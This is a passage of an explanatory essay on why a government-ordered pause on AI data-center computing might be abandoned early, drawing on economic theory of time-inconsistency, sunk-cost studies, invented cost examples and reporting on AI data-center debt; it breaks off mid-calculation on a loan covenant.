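# How to make a temporary pause on AI computing last its term: idle costs, creditors, lobbying and fear of rivals

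## What a temporary compute pause is and why a government might end its own early

A temporary compute pause is a government order that large AI data centers stop or sharply cut some or all of their computing for a stated period. "Compute" means the processing power of specialized AI chips. Developers use it to train new models, which takes thousands of chips running at once for weeks or months. They also use it for inference, which means running finished models to answer customers and brings in the revenue. People who want a pause mainly fear that models will become dangerous before anyone has learned to control them, and hope to use the time to catch up. Large data centers are the natural target because they are few, expensive and hard to hide.

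No government has ordered such a pause, so the only evidence on why one might end early comes from proposals and from economic theory about planners who abandon their own plans. Theory can show how a pause could end early, but not how often that would happen.

### Three kinds of pause

The most drastic proposal comes from Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc*, he wrote that if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak a safeguard, he would want a capability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, so that people had longer to get ready. It would be used if there were warning signs that a nearly superintelligent AI had begun to do things that risk catastrophe. Until then, he argues, having the capability would do developers little harm. He thinks one year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency,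 but he calls the scheme a stopgap because a laptop can probably do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

Buterin wants to leave consumer machines alone and switch off industrial hardware without exceptions (he suggests chips that stop working unless they receive weekly signatures from international bodies). The remaining 1 to 10 percent of computing power would therefore be mostly laptops and other small machines, while large data centers would shut down completely.

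*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much milder draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in disaster. The treaty would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure training, and any further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$, so the ban would forbid training runs of a size that companies had already completed. Existing models could keep serving customers as long as inspectors could verify that the chips were doing nothing else. Otherwise, the owner would have to power the chips off. Scher and colleagues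 considered shutting off all AI chips, which would leave a cheater further from success, but judged that this benefit did not clearly outweigh the drawbacks.

Their treaty has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years and a twelve-month notice period for any country that wants to leave. A government could still enact the same ban for only two years, and this would cost far less than Buterin's pause as long as inference stayed legal. But inference may not stay legal. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, written at the same institute, argues that a government must control inference as well once somebody has trained a model able to automate AI research or to do great harm directly. If nobody trusts the monitoring, the last resort is to power chips down in front of a rival's inspectors, which also ends the revenue from inference. Scher and colleagues judged in August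 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. A government planning a training ban now has to make that judgment again, and if the answer has changed, its pause may become nearly as drastic as Buterin's.

The third kind leaves every existing chip running. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2026, would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation to safeguard the public from AI's dangers. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office, describes a companion bill that would also stop the expansion of existing sites. The threshold is 20 megawatts, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.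 PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that neither chamber is likely to advance the legislation. Strictly speaking, the moratorium would not be a compute pause, because no computer would stop and it would end when Congress passed a safeguards law, whether strong or weak, rather than on a set date.

An imagined site makes the differences concrete. Suppose a data center draws 1 gigawatt, of which 600 megawatts serve customers and 400 megawatts train new models, and the owner plans a second hall next door. (The figures are round and invented.)

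| Kind of pause | Idle at the example site | Still running | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pause | All 1,000 megawatts | Nothing | One to two years pass |
| Training ban | Up to 400 megawatts at first, less as the owner turns training chips over to customers | 600 megawatts or more, if inspectors can verify the use | In the draft treaty, no set date |
| Construction halt | The plot for the second hall | All 1,000 megawatts | Congress passes a safeguards law |

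The soft pause stops all of the owner's income on the first day, while the training ban prevents the next product and the construction halt prevents growth. Pressure to restart should be strongest under the soft pause, which is also the only one of the three proposals with a stated length. The difficulty of making a pause last therefore applies mostly to the soft pause, or to a training ban that has gradually become more like one.

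### Plans that stop looking best

Economists have known for decades that a plan can collapse even without weak politicians or powerful companies, and the same could happen to a compute pause.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found that a person who has chosen the best plan for spending over time will generally not follow it if free to reconsider later, even if everything turns out as expected. This is called time-inconsistency, because the plan that was best when the person made it no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out.

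In Strotz's model, people abandon their own plans because of how they weigh the future. Let $\lambda(t)$ be the weight a planner gives to something $t$ years away. Strotz proved that the planner will stick to every plan only if $\lambda(t) = k^t$ for some constant $k$, which means that each extra year of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same whether the planner looks from 1956 or 1957.

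A planner who gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything later may choose a two-year pause and then want to end it early. Suppose the pause's last six months will cost 10 and bring a benefit of 15 some time after it ends. At the start, both lie in the future, so the planner halves them, compares 5 with 7.5, and includes those months. At month eighteen, the cost counts in full but the benefit is still halved, so the planner compares 10 with 7.5 and wants to stop, even though neither the cost nor the benefit has changed.

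*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a second reason a government might abandon its own plan, probably the more troubling one for a compute pause. The government in the paper weighs the future sensibly and has a fixed objective that everyone agrees on. The problem arises because other people guess what the government will do later and act on that guess today.

Their best-known example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses are there, the best course is to spend money protecting them with dams and levees. Suppose the government announces that it will never build any. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once enough of them have moved in, the government will find protection worthwhile. So they build houses, and army engineers then build levees. Everyone has acted rationally,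 yet the result is the one the government wanted to avoid. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* adds that the public learns from policymakers' past conduct, so people may not believe a promise that this time will be different.

The same problem can arise with chips instead of houses. Suppose a government announces a two-year soft pause and declares that idle hardware will get no early release. A chip company's customer has to decide whether to keep buying. If it believes the announcement, it should wait, because AI chips are useful for only a few years and a chip bought now would spend much of that time switched off. If it expects the pause to collapse after nine months, it should buy now so that it can be the first to resume work. When many firms expect an early end and buy chips, by month nine there is far more idle hardware than the government planned for, with more loans behind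 it, which makes an early restart more attractive.

If firms instead expect the pause to hold, they buy little, the idle stock stays small, and the government has less reason to give in. The same pause could therefore last its term or fail depending on what people believed about it at the start. This qualifies Buterin's claim that the capability to pause would do little harm before its use, because firms that know about it will adjust their purchases to how long they think a government would maintain a pause.

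In symbols, let $\pi_2$ be the government's policy in the second half of the pause, $x_1$ and $x_2$ what firms do in the first and second halves, and $S$ the social objective. The functions $X_1$ and $X_2$ describe how firms' choices respond to policy. A government that decides only when the second half arrives will choose $\pi_2$ so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

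A government choosing the best plan in advance has to add one more term to the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

The factor in front measures how strongly early purchases respond to the policy that firms expect later, and the bracket measures how much those purchases matter to society. By the second half the purchases are history. Nothing the government does can change them, so it drops the term and picks a different policy. (The vocabulary is confusing here. Kydland and Prescott call the policy that gives way "consistent", since it is the best choice at each moment, and the better plan "inconsistent".)

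The extra term also suggests a remedy, which is to limit new data centers or chip purchases for as long as the pause lasts. Firms that may not build or buy cannot accumulate a stock of chips that later becomes a reason to restart. In the same way, a law against building houses in the flood plain would stop people from building there, even though the threat to withhold levees could not. A construction halt does little by itself to stop AI development, but alongside a soft pause it would work like the building ban. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would similarly allow a cap on yearly chip production, though its aim is to keep countries from hoarding hardware before they leave the treaty. The limit would have to start early. Barnett warns that governments expecting a global ban may stockpile compute before it takes effect, and companies could do the same.

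Chips lose value much faster than houses, so buying them during a pause is a riskier bet than building on a flood plain. Nobody has data on how many firms would take that bet.

### Four reasons for an early end

The reversal in Strotz's model is called present bias, which Shefrin (2025) defines as "the excessive weighting of the present relative to the future". A telltale sign is that an official wants to restart the data centers today but would gladly agree to an identical pause beginning next year. Strotz noticed how familiar it is to hear a sentence that begins "I resolve, starting next". He thought a planner could respond by binding his future self or by choosing only among the plans he will actually follow. For a government, the second option might mean choosing a nine-month pause that it will complete over a two-year pause that it would end early.

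A shift in political influence can also end a pause early, by changing the objective itself. An election may bring in people who never wanted the pause, or companies may gain influence over the people already in office. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political power and lobby against restraint, and expects the public to come to depend on AI. If the original planners would continue the pause given today's facts but their successors will not, influence has shifted. It is debatable whether this counts as breaking a promise, since a party that won an election by opposing the pause never made one, but that distinction would be little comfort to a rival country that had shut down its own data centers in return.

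The flood-plain problem can arise without bias or lobbying. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. A threat or promise is no longer worth carrying out once others have acted on it. The threat to leave new chips idle was worth making while it might still deter purchases, but after the purchases, carrying it out only costs money. Kydland and Prescott give the example of patents, which encourage invention, although once the invention exists, society would gain by withdrawing the protection. Similarly, if one country pauses so that another will too, its promise has served its purpose once the other country switches off. This problem explains why a government ended its pause early if it would have continued with a smaller idle stock or with the rival still running.

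New information is a different kind of reason from these. If researchers found a reliable way to control the models that caused the alarm, or showed that the alarm was a mistake, the government would be right to end the pause early. Strotz thought that uncertainty about the future was the main reason people do not bind themselves more often.

A plan for a pause can include conditions as well as an end date, which makes it easier to tell whether a government that ends its pause early has learned something or is reneging. Kydland and Prescott note that planners can handle uncertainty by making each decision depend on what they observe. "Pause for two years, but resume if independent testers confirm a working method of control" is a complete plan, and a government that resumes on those terms has kept it. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency*, someone is inconsistent if they decide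 that they should do Y if X happens, and then don't do Y when X happens. When the plan doesn't cover an event, the fallback is to ask what the planners would have written had they thought of it. That leaves plenty of room for excuses, because any two years in AI will produce news that a government can point to.

A government has less room to justify ending a pause early if it publishes a forecast of the monthly costs at the outset. Costs that match the forecast are not new information, however painful they have become.

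Real cases will mix these reasons. For example, a government might announce a restart fourteen months into a two-year pause and cite a new safety study, when it was elected only four months earlier, chip orders have doubled since the pause began, and idle costs match the forecast. An observer should first check whether the pause plan listed this kind of study as grounds for resuming. If it did, the government has kept its word, even if other pressures were present. If it did not, and the original planners would not have accepted the study either, the observer should check when the chip orders rose. Kydland and Prescott point out that a change of administration alters expectations at once, before any policy changes. A jump in orders on the election result therefore suggests that firms were betting on the new government to end the pause, while a rise that began in the first month suggests that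 they never believed the old government would complete it.

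## Testing whether the pause will still look worth its cost halfway through

Before announcing a pause, a government can check whether each planned month will still be worth its cost when it comes. The test is to continue the pause as long as another month's benefit exceeds its cost. Money the government and the owners have already spent doesn't count, because stopping will not bring it back. A two-year pause can pass this test easily in the first month and fail it in the twelfth. This section shows how with invented numbers, then uses published estimates to indicate the real scale of the costs and psychology experiments to suggest how far people follow such a test at all.

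### A two-year plan that ends after one

Suppose each month of pause brings a benefit of 5 at some later date, because researchers have gained a month to make AI systems safer. The cost falls at once and grows as the pause goes on, so that in month $t$ it is $1 + t/6$. A government planning in advance weighs costs and benefits alike. The best length $T$ is the point where another month stops paying for itself:

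$$5 = 1 + \frac{T}{6}, \qquad T = 24.$$

Over 24 months the benefits add up to 120 and the costs to 72, for a net gain of 48. (These totals treat time as continuous.)

Now suppose the government has present bias and counts later benefits at 60 percent of their value. It then treats each month's benefit of 5 as 3, and the monthly cost of $1 + t/6$ reaches 3 at month 12. If the government stops there, it gives up 12 of the 48 units of net gain from the full pause, because the remaining twelve months would have brought benefits of 60 at a cost of 48.

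$T$ now stands for the month when the government ends the pause. For any weight $\beta$ on later benefits, $T = 6(5\beta - 1)$, and the government gives up $(24 - T)^2/12$ by stopping then.

| Weight on later benefits | Month the pause ends | Net gain given up, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 0 |
| 80% | 18 | 3 |
| 60% | 12 | 12 |
| 50% | 9 | 18.75 |
| 40% | 6 | 27 |

The last months of the pause are barely worth having, so ending it slightly early does little harm here. Ending it a year early does four times as much harm as ending it six months early.

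A patient government can also end the pause at month 12. Suppose it counts later benefits in full but gives the owners' losses more weight each month, perhaps because losing industries lobby harder. If that weight starts at 1 and rises by one eighteenth a month, it reaches 5/3 in month 12. That month's cost of 3 then counts as 5, equal to the benefit, and the government ends the pause.

The two governments look the same from outside, but their officials would give different answers if asked how long a pause beginning next year should last. Officials with present bias will want 24 months, while officials who now weigh the owners' losses at 5/3 will want 12. The first group might welcome a rule that keeps them from ending the pause early, while the second would try to repeal it.

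Both examples need a rising cost, because a government will change its mind halfway through only if something shifts as the months pass. If the monthly cost stayed at 1, the government with present bias would compare 3 with 1 every month and never want to end the pause. If the cost stayed at 3.5, the same government would refuse to start.

The amount of idle hardware could change during the pause. If owners begin with one unit and add a sixth of a unit every month, the cost after $t$ months is $1 + t/6$. This is a numerical example of the flood-plain problem. A freeze on chip purchases would stop this growth, and so could keep the halfway test from failing.

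The benefit of a pause could also shrink. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a soft pause left 10 percent of the world's computing power running, better algorithms would make up for the missing 90 percent in about 25 months at the slow rate and about 7 months at the fast rate. Those estimates come from years in which researchers had plenty of chips for experiments, so progress would probably slow during a pause. Even so, Barnett expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research as well as on chips.

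### When only a finished pause pays

Some benefits arrive all at once. A method for controlling AI systems that takes two years to build and test may be useless after eighteen months. Suppose, then, that the whole benefit of 120 comes only if the pause lasts its 24 months. After $s$ months, the cost still to come is

$$R(s) = 72 - s - \frac{s^2}{12}.$$

The remaining cost falls from 72 at the start to 48 at month 12 and 27 at month 18, while the reward for finishing stays the same. A government that counts the reward at 60 percent of its full value puts it at 72. Even if it counts all the remaining costs in full, the reward equals them on the first day, and finishing becomes more attractive each month. At the halfway point, the government weighs a reward of 72 against a remaining cost of 48.

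Quitting early also loses much more when the benefits come only on completion. If the government stops at month 18, it has paid 45 units and gets nothing. If benefits build up month by month, stopping then gives up 3 units.

The danger in this case is that the research takes longer than planned. If researchers report at month 18 that they need until month 30, the remaining cost rises from 27 to 60. That is still below the 72 at which this government values the reward, so it should continue. If they need until month 33, the remaining cost rises to about 79, and the government stops.

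A real pause would have both kinds of benefit. The extra time to prepare that Buterin wants for humanity seems to build up month by month, whereas a system for inspecting a rival's data centers is of little use until it works. A planner who worries that resolve will weaken at month 12 therefore has some reason to tie the pause to a project like the inspection system, provided its completion date is dependable.

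### What an idle data center costs

Converting these units into money requires care about which costs belong in the test. Take the example site, the imagined 1-gigawatt data center, and suppose that it cost \$40 billion to build and equip. The owner borrowed \$24 billion of this at 8 percent, to be repaid in equal installments over six years. Debt service, in billions of dollars a year, is therefore

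$$24 \times \frac{0.08}{1 - 1.08^{-6}} \approx 5.2.$$

While running, the site brings in \$7.8 billion a year in operating cash flow, which is customer income minus the cost of running the machines. While idle, it brings in nothing and costs \$0.6 billion a year for security, insurance and a skeleton staff. These figures are invented.

| Item | Amount | Kind of cost | What a restart changes |
|---|---|---|---|
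| Buildings and chips | \$40 billion, already spent | Sunk | Nothing |
| Debt service | \$433 million a month | Treated as sunk, since the owner owes it either way | Nothing |
| Upkeep while idle | \$50 million a month | Avoidable | The owner stops paying it |
| Operating cash flow | \$650 million a month | Forgone | The owner earns it again |

Another month of pause costs the owner the last two items, which total \$700 million. The owner's cash falls by \$483 million a month, because it pays for debt service and upkeep while earning nothing. The government should use the \$700 million to judge whether the pause is worth continuing, and the \$483 million to judge how long the owner can hold out before defaulting.

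An owner seeking sympathy may add up all three monthly figures and claim to be losing \$1.13 billion a month. That counts the same money twice, since the owner would have paid the debt service out of the operating cash flow. Over two years, the mistake raises the claimed loss from \$16.8 billion to \$27.2 billion. Officials should expect it in any claim for compensation.

The \$40 billion is toward the low end of published estimates for a gigawatt of data center capacity. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of about \$35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and \$50 to \$60 billion from the chip designer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives \$44 billion, including \$30 billion for computing hardware. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at \$47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which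 assembles servers, expects up to \$47 billion for sites with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, also estimates that owning and running a 1-gigawatt site costs about \$8.5 billion a year once the purchase price is spread over the equipment's life. That rises to about \$13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to \$7 billion if it lasts seven. Epoch's assumptions about power prices and usage imply an electricity bill of roughly \$0.6 billion a year, though Foxconn expects about \$1.3 billion. The owner of an idle site saves most of that bill, unless they have promised to buy the power regardless.

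Income is much less certain than cost, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) warn in *The Compute Coalition*. They estimate from a financial model that a 100-megawatt data center earns nearly \$200 million a month at full capacity. They consider the finances of a 1-gigawatt site similar, which would mean nearly \$2 billion a month, about three times the example site's income. Their figure assumes that customers pay \$10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 chip and use the chips 70 percent of the time, but buyers with long contracts usually pay less than the hourly price. Over a year, the example site's income would roughly equal the cost in Epoch's model, so \$700 million a month is a cautious estimate of what a gigawatt loses by standing idle.

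Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimate that opening a 100-megawatt site a year late loses \$543 million. That is about \$5.4 billion per gigawatt, compared with yearly revenue of well over \$20 billion per gigawatt. The loss is much smaller than the revenue because a late opening mostly postpones income, and the owner has typically not received the chips yet. Owners would be in the same position under a construction halt. A soft pause is worse for them because their chips are already installed and aging. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace chips every four years, so a two-year pause would use up half of a chip's working life.

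Their estimates also show no sign that monthly costs rise as a pause goes on. A three-month delay costs about \$59 million a month and an eighteen-month delay about \$49 million. But these figures assume a large technology company that pays from its own cash. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that when a project is built with borrowed money, interest compounds and a delay can make the deal collapse. Rental prices for existing chips tend to fall as newer ones come out, which would make idling an old chip cheaper each month. If costs climb steeply during a pause, the most likely causes are debt and newly bought chips, and a government can influence both.

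The test should also include losses to people other than the owner. Customers lose whatever the service was worth to them beyond its price, and that loss could easily grow as they run out of ways to manage without it. Barnett expects people to depend more on AI, which would also make the losses from restraint more visible, even where AI's dangers outweigh them.

### How much the bill falls if existing models keep running

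Barnett would ideally let existing models keep serving customers, to reduce the material and political burden of restraint, but doesn't estimate the saving. The example site, with 600 megawatts for customers and 400 for training, gives a rough idea. If the owner rents out the whole site and every megawatt earns the same, continuing to serve customers would preserve 60% of the rent.

If only the 400 megawatts are shut down, the owner loses \$3.12 billion a year in operating cash flow and pays \$0.24 billion a year in upkeep. Together these cost \$280 million a month, 60 percent less than the \$700 million for a full shutdown. The owner still can't quite cover the debt service, but the shortfall drops from \$483 million a month to about \$63 million.

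Turning some training chips over to customers would close the gap. The owner breaks even on cash once about 690 megawatts are serving customers, so moving 90 of the 400 megawatts used for training is enough. But every other owner will have the same idea, so prices will fall. If the whole site served customers, the owner could still cover the debt with operating cash flow down by as much as a third.

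A company that trains its own models might lose almost nothing until it would have had a new one to sell. If the pause covers its competitors too, they will have nothing new to sell either.

In the monthly test, suppose the saving of 60 percent applies everywhere. The cost in month 24 is then 2 instead of 5. The government that counts later benefits at 60 percent values that month's benefit at 3, so it continues to the end. Allowing service might make the pause less useful, for instance because companies can hide forbidden work among permitted work. But even if the monthly benefit fell by a third, this government would still complete the 24 months, for a net gain of about 51, compared with 36 from a full shutdown abandoned at month 12.

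A milder pause can therefore be worth more than a strict one because it lasts. But the one-third reduction is a guess, and it would be far too small if the models in service could speed up AI research. The saving also depends on being able to tell training from service. Barnett writes that the monitoring tools for this are still prototypes and demonstrations, and would need to withstand attacks by governments.

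### Money in chips, effort in politics

The monthly test leaves out the \$40 billion, but people find such sums hard to ignore. They tend to continue something because they have already put money, effort or time into it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. This could work for or against a pause, since owners have put money into chips and the government has put political effort into keeping those chips switched off.

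Industries have tried to exploit the sunk cost effect. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) quote a nuclear executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed. By the time opponents challenged the license, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop the project. The paper also quotes a U.S. senator who argued in 1981 that ending a waterway project after spending \$1.1 billion would mishandle taxpayers' money. A data center owner could use the same argument for putting idle chips back to work, and a minister could use it for finishing a pause with six months left.

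Arkes and Blumer ran ten experiments, mostly with students answering questions about imaginary situations. In one, 48 students imagined running an airline that had spent 90 percent of a \$10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar when a competitor brought out a better one. Forty-one said they would spend the last million to finish theirs. When 60 other students considered the same plane as a new proposal costing \$1 million, only 10 said yes. In a follow-up, students who imagined having already spent the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent, against 34 percent among those who did not. Officials well into a pause might overrate its prospects in the same way.

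Training in economics made little difference to how students treated sunk costs. Students who had already paid for a \$100 ski trip and a \$50 ski trip had to choose between them, and expected to enjoy the \$50 trip more. Of 61 economics students who had covered sunk costs that semester, 20 chose the \$100 trip, as did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. Officials in a finance ministry would probably not be immune either.

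Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets at a university theater and gave randomly chosen buyers a discount of \$2 or \$7. In the first half of the season, buyers who had paid the full \$15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the \$2 discount and 3.29 for those with the \$7 discount. In the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) object in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* that a higher price may have led buyers to expect better plays, which would have raised attendance without any sunk-cost effect.

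Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues avoided this problem in their own online experiment by telling 1,806 participants the possible prices in advance. Each bought a ticket to a paid counting task and then learned whether it had cost \$0.50, \$1.50 or \$2.50. People who paid \$2 more stayed at the task only 1.1 minutes longer, out of about 14. In a second experiment, on YouTube, longer compulsory advertisements led more people to leave before the video began and did not make people watch more of it overall. The researchers also list earlier field studies, on water purifiers, mosquito nets and school tutorials, in which paying more did not lead people to use them more.

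The wider literature is just as divided. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results and found a moderate average effect of about half a standard deviation. Most of the studies used hypothetical situations. In *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy* (Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues, 2007), people played a computer game about digging for treasure. The researchers expected players to stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach, but after varying eleven features of the game, they found a "surprisingly small" effect.

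Recent replications also suggest that the sunk cost effect is real but modest. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (Zhu and Feldman, 2025) repeated three older studies with 659 people and confirmed two, with smaller effects than the originals. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* used a well-known question and found that 90 percent of people would buy a theater ticket after losing \$10 in cash, but only 77 percent would replace a lost ticket. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), 23 percent of people who had worked for a lottery ticket refused to swap it for a plainly better one, compared with 7 percent of those who had been given theirs.

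*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) reports the result least favourable to the hope that sunk effort will protect a pause. Participants made a first investment and then chose whether to put in more to continue. The larger the first investment, the less likely they were to continue. When the researchers asked about hypothetical cases, they found the usual sunk-cost effect, in which a larger past investment makes people more likely to continue, so people may describe themselves as more stubborn than they are.

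There is less evidence about political effort than about money. In two experiments with 36 and 89 participants, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, had people solve arithmetic problems to advance imaginary projects. People were more willing to take on another problem if they had already solved one for the same project. When the next problem was hard, they were also more likely to continue if the first had been hard too. The results suggest that past effort, like past spending, can make people more likely to continue, although mental arithmetic is very different from passing a law against an industry's opposition.

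Roth and colleagues separate decisions about using something already paid for, such as a ticket, from decisions about putting more into an unfinished project. The sunk-cost effect fades with time in the first kind and grows in the second. Owners of idle chips resemble the ticket holder, and a government in the middle of a pause resembles the manager of the unfinished project. If the pattern carried over, the waste of idle chips would trouble people most in the early months, and the government's attachment to its pause would strengthen later. But the evidence comes from studies of individuals, most of them students, and the experiment by Negrini and colleagues contradicts the prediction that attachment would strengthen.

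An election would weaken the attachment anyway, because the new leaders may have put no effort into the pause. When Arkes and Blumer described the unfinished plane as another company's project, 64 percent of students wanted to complete it, compared with 85 percent when students imagined running the company themselves. But a similar change to the ski-trip question made no clear difference.

Owners would want to restart even without any bias. Arkes and Blumer describe how Thomas Edison, whose lamp factory's costs were mostly sunk, raised output by 25 percent while adding only 2 percent to production costs. He sold the extra lamps abroad below their full average cost. The same reasoning applies to an idle data center. Epoch's full-cost figure of \$8.5 billion a year matters when deciding whether to build, but once the site exists, any income above the running costs is worth having. Owners will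 therefore press for a restart even if demand for AI has fallen so far that nobody would build the site today.

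## Finding when lenders will start to press for a restart

Owners want a restart from the first day of a pause, but their lenders have little reason to press for one while payments keep arriving. A planner can use the owner's cash reserve, loan terms and customer contracts to estimate when payments would stop. Because no lender has been through a compute pause, the estimate must rely on contract law and worked examples. The credit market of late 2026 and past payment holidays give some idea of what lenders would do once payments stopped.

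### How lenders finance AI data centers

Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell bonds in their own names and repay them from everything they earn. Their bondholders have no claim on a particular data center, so a shutdown would have to hurt the whole company before it endangered the payments. Smaller companies more often borrow against one project. They set up a separate company that owns only the site, and the lenders rely on its rent for repayment.

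Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly \$50 billion of such debt behind data centers for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. About \$34.5 billion of it is for chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, with the racks as collateral. The chip supplier Broadcom has promised to cover losses on \$30 billion of this debt, up to a reported \$29 billion. Most of that \$30 billion pays 5.75 percent interest. The other \$4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't back and which is repaid last, pays 8.5 percent. Another \$15.2 billion finances five sites, and Google will bear part of the loss if the tenant, Fluidstack, stops paying rent.

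Much of this is private credit, meaning loans made directly by investment funds. Funds managed by Apollo led the chip loan. Eagle Point is lending about \$1.3 billion for a Texas data center for Anthropic as part of a \$16 billion package, according to *Eagle Point lends \$1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026).

Large cloud companies also support borrowing that doesn't appear as their own. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), explains that a cloud company typically takes a minority stake in a separate company, which borrows to build the data center. The cloud company then signs a long lease and may add guarantees. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the promises work like debt but mostly stay off the cloud company's balance sheet, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Some newer leases are short, but the tenant must make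 up the landlord's loss if it doesn't renew, according to the trade publication IFR.

The Federal Reserve counted more than \$680 billion of new AI-related debt in 2026 by October, compared with \$130 billion in all of 2023 (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches \$599 Billion in 2026*, 2026). That count omits some private loans. The Fed also estimated that borrowers owed more than \$1.1 trillion in public AI-related debt (樊, *美联储重磅报告*, 2026).

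The companies' commitments are larger than their debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds \$3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven companies have about \$3 trillion of commitments that don't count as debt on their balance sheets. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about \$895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune, November 2026). Other companies use such commitments to get loans.

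The largest U.S. banks have close to \$1 trillion in AI exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly \$1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That figure includes lending and other exposure to big technology firms and utilities, many of which could get through a pause without defaulting. The Fed also lists pension funds, insurers, mutual funds and private-debt funds among those that could bear losses. Widespread defaults would therefore affect ordinary savers and be harder for a government to ignore.

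### Who owes what once the chips are off

A shutdown order would probably cut off an owner's income but leave its debts in place. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, treats a government order that makes performance impracticable as a possible excuse for not performing. An owner could therefore stop serving customers without breaking its contracts, and the customers could stop paying. But the order would not bar loan payments, so the installments would remain due unless the loan contract makes an exception.

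Equipment leases can be even stricter. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the commercial law of nearly every U.S. state, a business that leases equipment through a financing company generally has to keep paying once it accepts the goods. If Anthropic's chip lease falls under this rule, Anthropic would owe rent on idle racks throughout a pause. The lenders would turn to Broadcom only after Anthropic stopped paying.

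A dispute over a large data center in New Mexico raises these questions. Oracle has promised to lease the site and will use it to serve OpenAI. The project fell behind after a state official rejected part of the plans. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, the legal term for events beyond a party's control that may excuse it from a contract. The notice reserved Oracle's right to delay payments but did not cancel the lease, according to Peck (2026) in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks*. *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, by 董, relays a report by The Information in which people familiar with the site's \$18 billion loan said that Oracle would owe the rent even if the site never got power. One banker still expected some banks to demand stricter protection.

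If a delay at one site can cause such a dispute, a national shutdown order would cause hundreds. A government could prevent some of them by stating in the order which payments continue.

Lenders to unfinished sites are the most exposed, and a construction halt alongside a soft pause would put them in trouble first. *AI基建债成了烫手山芋？* (董), citing the Financial Times, reports that Google's support for the \$15 billion of debt on the Texas site begins only when the site is complete. Until then, the site earns no rent and has no guarantor. Customers may also be free to leave. *The \$10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic can walk away from a \$45 billion deal with the data center company Nscale if a major West Virginia project falls behind schedule.

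### From the order to a default

The example site's owner borrowed \$24 billion and loses \$483 million in cash for every idle month. Suppose it has a reserve of \$2.6 billion, enough for six months of debt service, which is a common size in project lending. Because the owner must pay for upkeep too, the reserve lasts

$$\frac{2.6}{0.483} \approx 5.4 \text{ months},$$

less than a quarter of a 24-month pause.

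Lenders can step in before the money is gone. Many loans include a covenant that compares the borrower's operating cash flow over the past twelve months with its debt service. Suppose the cash flow must be at least 1.2 times the debt service, and the lenders check every quarter. Before the pause the site earns \$7.8 billion a year and owes \$5.2 billion, a ratio of 1.5. After $m$ idle months, up to twelve, the ratio is

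$$\frac{7.8 - 0.7m}{5.2}.$$

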